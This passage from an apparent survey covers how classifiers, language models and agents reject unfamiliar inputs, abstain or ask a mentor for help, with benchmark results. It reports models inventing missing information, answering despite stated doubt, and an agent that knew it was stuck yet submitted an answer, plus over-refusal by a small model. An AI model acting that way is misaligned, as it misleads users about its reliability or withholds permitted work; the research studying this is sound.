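| OpenMax and other distance scores | Unknown inputs have unusual features | A new species of shark |
| Accepting a fixed distance around each example | A minimum gap between known and unknown features | A new class inside that gap |
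| Guaranteed detection rate | An unlabelled sample with the same new classes, and a limit on their share | A species that first arrives later |
| Joker label | New classes appear as they did in past data | A move to different surroundings |
| Abstention with test inputs | The test inputs, and one labelling rule from a given family | An aeroplane, if the labels are "cat" and "dog" |
| Certified low confidence | A model or sample of outliers, and distance between pixels | An unfamiliar photograph outside the certified regions |

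The approaches also differ in when they can decide whether to reject an input. A distance score can be used to reject a single input as soon as it arrives, but Rejectron needs a batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running it once a day to review images that a filter has already classified. That is useful for finding a new disease in last week's scans, but too late for a robot that must decide whether to pick up the object in front of it.

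## "None of the above" and "I don't know" in language models

Programs that handle written requests need a reject option too. A banking assistant typically sorts each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as "transfer money" or "check balance", and takes the matching action. If a customer asks for something else, the assistant should reply that it cannot help instead of picking the closest intent.

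*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset for this problem, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests such as "how are my sports teams doing". The out-of-scope requests are near unknowns because the same kind of paid contributors wrote them in the same style as the others. Collecting them was laborious because only about 69% of the requests written to be out of scope actually were.

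The extra class works as it does for images. The classifier trains on 100 examples of each of the 150 known intents, plus 100 out-of-scope requests labeled as a 151st intent. The table shows results for BERT, the most accurate classifier in the comparison on the known intents.

| Method | Known requests given the right intent | Out-of-scope requests recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class, 100 outliers | 96.9% | 40.3% |
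| Extra class, 250 outliers | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold on confidence | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate known-or-unknown step, 250 outliers | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Separate step, 250 outliers and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

The extra class did worse than a threshold when trained with 100 outliers, but better with 250. The best result from any classifier was only 66%. Thousands of outliers taken from Wikipedia, a source that Thulasidasan and colleagues also used, did not help BERT. Encyclopaedia sentences differ from requests in style, so a network can probably separate the two without learning which requests the assistant supports.

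The extra class with 250 outliers wrongly rejected at most 3.3% of known requests, since these rejections are included in the error rate on known requests. The low recognition rates for out-of-scope requests partly reflect new topics, because the test requests mostly came from different writing prompts than those in training.

Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026), but some leave out its hardest part, the out-of-scope requests. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) scores these requests as a "none" class and reports that two earlier papers dropped them when using language models to group the dataset's requests.

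### Three reasons not to answer

A language model that writes its own replies produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from a list of intents. At each step, it uses softmax to divide the probability among all the tokens in its vocabulary. It can already write "I don't know" because those words are in the vocabulary, but whether it does so at the right time depends on its training.

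A model may lack a fact, such as a little-known person's birthday. A question may have no answer, perhaps because it rests on a false assumption or leaves out a necessary detail. An input may also fall outside what the developers prepared the model for, as when a news summariser receives a recipe. Out-of-scope requests are of this last kind, as were most of the unknown photographs in earlier experiments. Research on "I don't know" has mostly dealt with missing facts and unanswerable questions.

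### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a special token, [IDK], to the vocabulary of existing language models and continued to train them on ordinary text. Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of France" and the model has to predict the last word. If it ranks "France" first, training uses the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty on any probability that [IDK] receives. If it ranks another word first, training moves a share λ of the target from "France" to [IDK]:

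$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{highest}}}\right).$$

If the model gives "Germany" 60% and the correct word, "France", 15%, λ is 0.375, and the target becomes 62.5% "France" and 37.5% [IDK]. The correct word always keeps at least half of the target probability. [IDK] can still get the model's highest probability when the model cannot predict the correct word. This is because the correct word varies from sentence to sentence, while [IDK] receives a share of the target whenever the model is clearly wrong.

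The training signal comes from the model's own mistakes, so the method needs no outliers. In this respect, [IDK] is more like Mozannar and Sontag's deferral output than an unknown class. Cohen and colleagues found that the limit of one half and the penalty were both important safeguards. When they simply replaced the usual loss, the model learned to always put most of its probability on [IDK].

They tested the method on factual questions rewritten as sentences to complete. Training included no question-and-answer datasets, so this tests whether behavior learned on ordinary text carries over to questions. For Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the table gives results per 1,000 questions, calculated from the published precision and recall.

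| Method | PopQA: right | PopQA: wrong | PopQA: declined | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 355 | 645 | 0 | 520 | 480 | 0 |
| Threshold on confidence | 206 | 113 | 681 | 411 | 173 | 416 |
| Agreement among several answers | 204 | 93 | 703 | 525 | 241 | 234 |
| [IDK] token | 205 | 57 | 738 | 520 | 197 | 283 |

On TriviaQA, the token removed more than half of the wrong answers with no net loss of right ones. On PopQA, it removed about nine tenths of the wrong answers, but also more than 40% of the right ones. The third method in the table samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and declines to answer unless more than half have the same meaning. Its results were fairly close to the token's without retraining, but the model has to answer every question several times.

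The [IDK] token suits short answers better than long texts. When Cohen and colleagues had the model write summaries, they ignored the token because it was likely to appear somewhere in a long passage. The factual questions all had answers, so these results cover only cases where the model lacks a fact.

### Fine-tuning on questions the model gets wrong

Another method teaches the model to decline in ordinary words. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer all the questions in a training set, then sorted the questions by whether it got them right. In one version, the target for each question the model got wrong is a phrase such as "The answer is unknown", and the other questions keep their correct answers. They then fine-tuned the model with ordinary cross-entropy.

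To test whether this carried over, Zhang and colleagues trained on about half of the topics in two collections and tested on both halves. ParaRel contains simple facts, such as a person's citizenship, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives rounded results per 100 questions for a model with 13 billion parameters, calculated from its accuracy and the share of questions it answered.

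| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning: right | Ordinary fine-tuning: wrong | Refusal training: right | Refusal training: wrong | Refusal training: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, topics in training | 67 | 33 | 38 | 6 | 56 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 42 | 58 | 23 | 7 | 70 |
| MMLU, subjects in training | 43 | 57 | 24 | 18 | 57 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 51 | 49 | 33 | 16 | 52 |

The tendency to refuse carried over well to new ParaRel topics, where wrong answers fell from 58 to 7, but right answers also fell from 42 to 23. On familiar topics, some right answers were lost for another reason. This version discards the correct answers to questions the model failed, while ordinary fine-tuning trains on them.

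The main version of the method avoids this waste by keeping every correct answer and adding "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The probability of "sure" then contributes to a confidence score. In four of six comparisons on new topics, this score ranked right answers above wrong ones better than ordinary fine-tuning did. Another variant identifies uncertain questions without using correct answers. It asks the model each question ten times and marks the half of the questions with the least consistent answers as "unsure".

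Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as how long an invented animal lives. With the main version of the method, the 13-billion-parameter model refused 96% to 98% of them, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. The training questions all had correct answers, so learning to refuse when it lacked a fact seems to have led the model to refuse unanswerable questions too.

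But these tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, refused more than 98% of them when trained with the "answer is unknown" version, but it also refused almost 98% of the MMLU questions on new subjects. It got about a quarter of the rest right, as expected from guessing among four options.

### "None of the above" among the options

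In a multiple-choice question, the extra class can be one of the options. Zhang and colleagues did some of their training on FEVER, a dataset of claims with evidence, where the options are "supports", "refutes" and "not enough info". The loss is cross-entropy on the letter of the correct option, so the model learns "not enough info" like any other class, from examples where the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim.

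"None of the above" is a stronger claim than "I don't know". If a question about the capital of Australia offers only Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, a model that has learned that the capital is Canberra can confidently choose "none of the above", but a model that hasn't has no more reason to choose it than to choose Sydney. A test with this option therefore rewards knowledge of the right answer, and a model that scores well may still guess when it lacks a fact.

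Most multiple-choice questions offer no such option, so the model has to decline in its own words. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this by taking existing exam problems and removing the information before the final question. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, recognised that information was missing in 53% of multiple-choice science questions and 70% of multiple-choice mathematics questions, but in 91% of mathematics problems without options. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's o1 were 78%, 70% and 95%. Listing options may encourage a model to pick one, although the questions also differ in subject and difficulty.

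On a mostly multiple-choice set of tests, the [IDK] token did only slightly better than a plain confidence threshold. Per 1,000 questions, the original Mistral model gave 282 right answers and 718 wrong ones. With the token, it gave 208 right and 218 wrong, so it lost about a quarter of its right answers but avoided most of its errors. With the confidence threshold, it gave 185 right and 226 wrong.

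### Questions that have no definite answer

The exam problems are a small part of AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted them into six overlapping kinds. The last column gives the share of questions on which Llama 3.1 8B abstained. Abstaining can mean declining to answer, asking for clarification or pointing out what is wrong with the question.

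| Kind of question | Example | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | Do winged leopards fly faster than birds? | 53% |
| Out of date | What is the current rating of a recent television series? | 95% |
| Subjective | A moral dilemma on which people disagree | 73% |
| Missing context | A medical question without the patient's details | 69% |
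| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss a tournament? | 82% |

The benchmark also includes answerable questions, to detect needless refusals. On most datasets, nearly all the abstentions were appropriate, so the models erred mainly by answering when they should have abstained. Another language model labelled which replies were abstentions, and its labels matched human judgements in 88% of a sample.

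The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025. Qwen2.5 32B had the best average, 71%, and GPT-4o averaged 69%. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. Llama 3.1 averaged 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. Results varied widely between datasets. Models were nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions, but almost never abstained on a medical dataset with the patients' details removed.

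Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and found that training a model to reason at length before answering made it worse at abstaining.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same, trained to reason (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
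| The same, trained to reason (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Abstention fell by an average of 24 percentage points, and fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasises. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not improve abstention, and sometimes made it worse. The models often invented the missing information. In other cases, they expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models often detect that a problem is unsolvable but fail to state it.

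This suggests that much of the problem is in how models turn doubt into a reply. It fits this view that when Kirichenko and colleagues told models to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and to ask about unclear ones, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, with little increase in needless abstention. At least one reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, already abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, as often as the ordinary Llama 3.3, though there is no version of o1 without reasoning training to compare it with.

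### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because the usual tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than declining. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

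"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rules might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with some invented facts.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

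$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t},$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 80%, a wrong answer costs 4 points, which amounts to Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2. Stating the target matters because the best policy depends on it. A cautious model would do badly on a test without a penalty, and a bold one would do badly on a test with a large penalty.

Scoring cannot be the only cause, because some errors arise before any test. A language model first learns to imitate a large collection of text, and Kalai and colleagues proved lower limits on its errors at that stage, even if the text contains no mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to invent birthdays in at least 20% of cases. This is the same Good–Turing estimate that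 Xie and colleagues used to predict how often new classes will appear. A model that always answers "I don't know" is not subject to the limit, but it would imitate the text poorly. Later training could teach the model to decline when it lacks a fact, and the way its answers are scored can affect whether it learns to do so.

The argument's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much test scores shape actual models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another pressure in the same direction. Developers often train models to produce replies that people rate highly, and people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. Kirichenko and colleagues found that one relevant training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, lowered the average abstention rate from 67% to 66% in a large model and from 53% to 51% in a small one. These drops are in the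 predicted direction but far smaller than the losses in the two reasoning models.

### Results from late 2026

At least one prominent test, AA-Omniscience by the company Artificial Analysis, now penalises wrong answers. It asks factual questions from several fields, and its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with declined questions counting as zero. This matches Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a confidence target of 50%.

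The highest index was 33 in the generation of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. It rose to 44 with GPT-6 Astra, and then to 54 with Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' late-2026 leaderboard. Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy. The table compares the most accurate models on the oldest and newest of these leaderboards. The last two columns are calculated from the index and the accuracy.

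| Model | Index | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

When GPT-5.5 did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 86% of the time, compared with about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. Newer models thus guess less often, but Claude Fable 5.1 still gave at least twice as many wrong answers as refusals.

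The leaderboard also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer rather than declining. At one point, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model far smaller than the leading ones. A model can get a rate this low by declining to answer nearly every question, as with R-Tuning's refusal tests, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

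These results concern facts that a model doesn't know. They don't show whether models of late 2026 are better than those in AbstentionBench at noticing a false premise or a missing detail. A model could improve on the first kind of question and not the second, since recognising that a dosage question omits the patient's weight depends more on reading the question carefully than on knowing an obscure fact.

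### Inputs outside the model's training

A penalty for wrong answers encourages a model to decline when it estimates that it is likely to be wrong, but that estimate may also be wrong on an unfamiliar kind of input. Kalai and colleagues list such inputs as a separate cause of errors, and neither their scoring rule nor AA-Omniscience addresses them directly.

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *AP-OOD*, using language models built for a single task. They describe a known failure of models trained to summarise BBC articles. Given a CNN article, such a model may produce only "All images are copyrighted". The input is still English-language news, so even a modest change of source can cause nonsense.

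Their detector examines the features that the model computes for each token of the input. An earlier method averaged these features over the whole text and measured how far the average was from the averages of the training texts. But averaging can hide what makes a text unusual. Suppose each familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), and each unfamiliar text has one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1). The average is (0, 0) in both cases. The new method learns several directions in feature space and, for each, gives more weight to the tokens that point that way, so it can distinguish the two kinds of text.

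For a summariser trained on BBC articles, the unfamiliar inputs were CNN articles, articles from other newsrooms, Reddit posts and chat conversations. The table gives FPR95, which here is the share of unfamiliar texts accepted.

| Score | CNN articles | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its own summary (perplexity) | 78% | 63% |
| Distance of the averaged input features | 92% | 40% |
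| Best earlier method on the input features | 74% | 28% |
| New method | 13% | 5% |

The model's confidence in its output was a poor measure of whether an input was unfamiliar. The new method did far better without any outliers in training, though it can use them when they are available. Similarly, in the time series results, distances between features could be used to detect unfamiliar signals that were missed using softmax scores. The result also suggests that a model trained to write "I don't know" about missing facts may need a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

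Such a check does not yet work for every task. In English-to-French translation, Hofmann and colleagues reduced the share of unfamiliar texts that were accepted only from 77% to 70%. It is also hard to define which inputs are unfamiliar to a general-purpose model, because its training text covers so many subjects and styles.

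## Agents that ask for help when an input is rejected

A classifier can leave a rejected photograph unlabelled, but an agent, such as a robot or a program that operates a computer, still has to do something next. It can ask a mentor, meaning a person or a more capable system. In the simplest design, the agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and computes a novelty score. If the score is below a threshold, the agent chooses its own action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, who chooses the action or supplies missing information. The agent may also learn from the answer.

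A designer can replace the novelty detector with an "ask" action that the agent learns to use from reward, with a penalty for each question. The agent then learns to ask wherever help raised its reward by more than the penalty. It gains nothing from asking in training situations that it already handles well, and situations absent from training provide no reward to learn from. A learned ask action therefore has the same weakness as a classifier's deferral output, because it is trained on familiar difficulties and its behaviour in new situations is a side effect of that training. A novelty detector needs no experience of asking, but it depends on a score that separates novel situations from familiar ones.

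### Why the misses cluster

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 steps, of which 100 are novel. Its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar steps and 40% of the novel ones, so its FPR95 is 40%.

| Steps | Agent asks | Agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| 99,900 familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 |
| 100 novel | 60 | 40 |

The agent asks its mentor 5,055 questions, of which 60, or about one in 84, concern a novel situation. At a minute per question, the mentor spends 84 hours answering. If the other questions bring no benefit, asking is worthwhile only when a mistake in a novel situation is worse than having to answer 84 questions. A mentor who receives so many needless questions may also start to approve actions without looking closely.

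The 40 misses are unlikely to be spread evenly over the kinds of novelty. Suppose the 100 novel steps include ten kinds of situation, each occurring ten times. If the detector had an independent 60% chance of catching each step, it would miss all ten occurrences of a given kind only about once in 10,000 cases. But if the detector has no feature that distinguishes a kind of situation, it will miss that kind every time, and the 40 misses may be four kinds missed ten times each.

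Learning from the answers increases this difference. The agent asks about the other six kinds, learns what to do, and eventually handles them alone. It never asks about the four it misses, so it isn't corrected. If nobody notices the resulting mistakes, the agent may add these situations to its record of what is familiar.

### Novelty in a sequence of steps

Much of the research on such agents uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) created unfamiliar environments by corrupting the agent's observations or changing the physics. A single observation may not reveal a change in physics, just as a driver may not be able to tell an icy road from a wet one until braking.

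Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, note that earlier studies had not agreed on what counts as out-of-distribution for such an agent. They define it in terms of transitions, the steps from one state to the next after an action. A transition is out-of-distribution if its probability in use differs from its probability in training. Under this definition, the car's failure to slow down is out-of-distribution even if the road looks ordinary.

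Disturbances also tend to last. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built tests with anomalies that are correlated over time, and proposed DEXTER, a detector that extracts features from a series of observations. Such a detector has many chances to catch a faulty sensor, but the alarm may come too late if the agent can do much harm in the first few steps.

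### A coin in an unfamiliar place

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the far right in training, the agent may learn to run right rather than to get the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could correct an agent that had learned the wrong goal. They trained the agent on levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent could ask an expert to choose its next action. The expert was a second agent trained on the changed levels. They tested each method for deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking.

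Five of the methods had the agent ask for help when its confidence in its action was low. All five did better than the agent alone, with no significant differences among them. But the agent mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was what had changed.

Trinh and colleagues also tried an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, which learns to place familiar inputs close to a central point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. The detector barely improved on the confidence methods when it used the raw image, but did better when it used the agent's own features. Asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the confidence methods and roughly matched the detector. They suspect that random requests help because many come early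 in the level, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin.

The researchers trained two policies for when to ask, using reward on the changed levels, which a designer normally could not do. Both far outperformed every other method, showing that much better rules for asking existed. The policy that received the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, having learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay.

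Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably do not represent the coin at all. In training, the agent got the coin by running right, so it did not need to recognise it. The network that could not tell dogs from cats failed for the same reason. In CoinRun, even a policy trained with reward in the right levels could not learn from those features to ask about the coin.

### Handing over control in 19 environments

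A few months later, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. In its benchmark, YRC-Bench, the agent trains alone and can hand control to the expert only during the test, which uses unfamiliar levels. Each step under the expert's control subtracts α times the average reward per step, with α varied between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an agent that leaves everything to the expert receives a total reward of about zero.

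The designer has no access to the expert or the test levels when choosing a threshold, so Danesh and colleagues simulate the gap between training and test. They train a weaker version of the agent on a few levels, then let it act in the full range of training levels with the properly trained agent as its expert. They choose the threshold that works best in this simulation. Methods tuned this way performed better in 14 of the 19 environments, and tuning directly on the test levels rarely improved them much. However, the researchers excluded environments where they could not build a suitably weak agent, and the simulation had performed poorly in many of those.

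No method came first in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, again beat more elaborate methods in several environments. Confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD, a dedicated novelty detector, in 10 environments.

In 10 environments, a network trained by reward on the test levels did substantially better than the practical methods. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple. That is probably part of the explanation, but the network had also practised with the expert on the test levels. In 15 environments, such networks did better with the raw observations than with only the agent's features or action probabilities. The missing coin therefore seems to be one case of a common problem, although training with the agent's features alone still worked in some environments.

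### Robots with a calibrated threshold

A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may see a plastic bowl and a metal one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system for handling such instructions. A language model proposes four next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

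A method called conformal prediction determines which options are plausible enough to keep. The designer collects 400 example tasks with the right option marked and records the probability the model gave that option in each task. To succeed in 85% of tasks, the robot uses a threshold that about 85% of these probabilities exceed. If the threshold is 10% and the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both options remain, and the robot asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl gets 93%, only that option remains, and the robot acts.

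In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. The robot succeeded in 74% of trials, against a target of 75% and compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. The method does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate, because poor probabilities lead to more questions. In planning tests for a kitchen robot, PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5 both reached 87% correct plans, but the system asked for help in 67% of tasks with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

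The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the 400 examples. A robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in a workshop. Even in the same kitchen, the guarantee covers only the average over all tasks. If 5 tasks in 1,000 are novel, the robot can fail all five and still succeed on 85% of all tasks.

The option "not listed here" resembles a catch-all hypothesis. It helps when the model detects that none of its proposals fits, because the person can then supply the missing action. But the model only receives a text description of the scene. Ren and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes this description covers the relevant objects and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. If the robot's vision system does not report that a bowl is metal, nothing in the language model's input would prompt it to ask about the metal.

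### A learned help signal under changed conditions

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network to detect when a robot arm needs help. The arm's controller generates movements as a series of tokens, the way a language model generates text. The network takes four measures of uncertainty for each token as input, and it learns from recordings in which an expert marked every step where the robot was making no progress. It therefore learns a "help" class from examples of the robot's own failures.

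The researchers tested it on ordinary recordings and on recordings with new positions and unfamiliar objects. They compared it with a conformal threshold on the average uncertainty, set to miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help.

| Recordings | Needed help and asked, learned signal | Needed help and asked, conformal threshold | Requests justified, learned signal | Requests justified, conformal threshold |
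|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 82% | 80% | 32% |
| Changed conditions | 43% | 75% | 73% | 45% |
| Both, after training on both | 70% | 80% | 78% | 43% |

Under changed conditions, the learned signal missed more than half of the steps where the agent needed help. The conformal threshold missed fewer, 25%, but this exceeded its 20% limit because its guarantee no longer applied. Its overall accuracy was 50%.

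More varied training data helped in a third setting. Karli and colleagues tested the signal on simulated tasks with a differently trained controller, and counted how often it called for help at least once in a failed attempt. A network trained on ordinary recordings did so in 39% of failures, one also trained on the changed conditions did so in 72%, and one trained on the simulation itself, with labels only for whole attempts, did so in 91%. What the network learned about uncertainty thus partly carried over to new tasks.

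*RoboThink* (2026) describes a robot controller that calls a language-model agent to identify disturbances, such as a steady drift in the robot's movements. When the drift reversed partway through a task, the agent reported the reversal one call late, and the robot succeeded in 51% of attempts. After the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying the drift might change, the agent reported the reversal at its first opportunity. With that sentence, the agent could look for a known possibility, which is much easier than looking for an unspecified one.

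The robot waits a median of 8.2 seconds each time it calls for help, and false alarms spoiled 7% of attempts without drift. In one set of tests with unexpected events in the scene, success stayed at 20% because the agent could not supply a skill that the controller lacked.

### Language-model agents that can ask

Agents built on language models can ask for help by writing a message, but they differ widely in how often they do. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each of office tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the task, respectively. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

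In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents ask about the right things. They took 300 programming and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing details, making them ambiguous or adding contradictions. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". A tool answered the agent's questions if they addressed one of the gaps and otherwise labeled them irrelevant. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

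| Model and task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
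| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The fall in solved tasks is steep partly because an agent must resolve every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in 41% of tasks. The share of gaps the agents asked about is a more direct measure, and it was at most 61%.

In 45% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.6 failed to follow the user's intention on database tasks, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A better novelty score alone would not have fixed these failures, because the agent had already recognised the problem. The same is true of the reasoning models that expressed doubt and then answered.

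The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask questions. It gained 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. On these points alone, asking a question raises the expected score if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The model also received a reward at the end based on the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, it asked better questions and solved more of the held-out test tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

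This is evidence that a learned ask action can carry over to another subject. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. However, the same kinds of gap appeared in both subjects. An agent that has learned to look for missing definitions and contradictory requirements may not have learned to notice when its whole approach no longer applies.

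Other systems use different evidence to decide when to ask. *AgentAsk* (2025) is trained on failure logs from teams of agents, then refined by reinforcement learning with limits on delay and cost. *CONTRA* (2026) needs no training. It runs code, among other methods, to find questions whose answers would change what a program does. *LHAW* (2026) measures how much performance improves per question, which reveals needless questions.

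### Gaps that do not look like gaps

An agent must notice that information is missing before it can ask for it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed three kinds of information from 48 computer tasks: the goal, the context (such as which file to use) and the constraints (such as which data the agent may not open). The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four programs that manage the models' tools, in 20,160 runs. The agents could ask questions but received no reply. To estimate success after a reply, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's results on the complete instructions.

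| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, estimated with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77% | 99% | 77% | – |
| Goal missing | 14% | 93% | 13% | 37% |
| Context missing | 21% | 92% | 19% | 29% |
| Constraints missing | 78% | 5% | 0% | 3% |

When the goal was missing, agents often could not proceed, and some asked. When the constraints were missing, they finished as many tasks as usual but broke the constraints in nearly every run. That failure rate is partly a product of the test, because nobody had told the agents about the constraints. But replies would have helped little, because the agents seldom asked about constraints. A task with an unstated constraint looks complete to an agent, just as a level with a misplaced coin looked normal to an agent whose features left out the coin.

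How often agents asked for help depended more on the managing program than on the model. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in 27% of runs with a program called NullClaw and in 9% to 11% with the other three. A designer can therefore change how often an agent asks without retraining the model.

### Guarantees for agents with a mentor

Trial and error is dangerous when a mistake cannot be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that most algorithms with proven guarantees essentially try every behaviour, which is acceptable only if no single mistake is too serious. It recommends that AI systems in high-stakes uses have a designated supervisor they can ask for help.

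Cohen and Hutter (2020) had already designed an idealised agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It keeps a list of world-models, which are hypotheses about how its environment responds to actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It judges each plan by the worst result any of these models predicts, and prefers the plan with the best worst case.

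To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both models were right. If this exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor act. It also lets the mentor act whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

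Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe, provided the agent's models are complex enough to describe it. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1 - \beta}{c_E \, w(\mu)},$$

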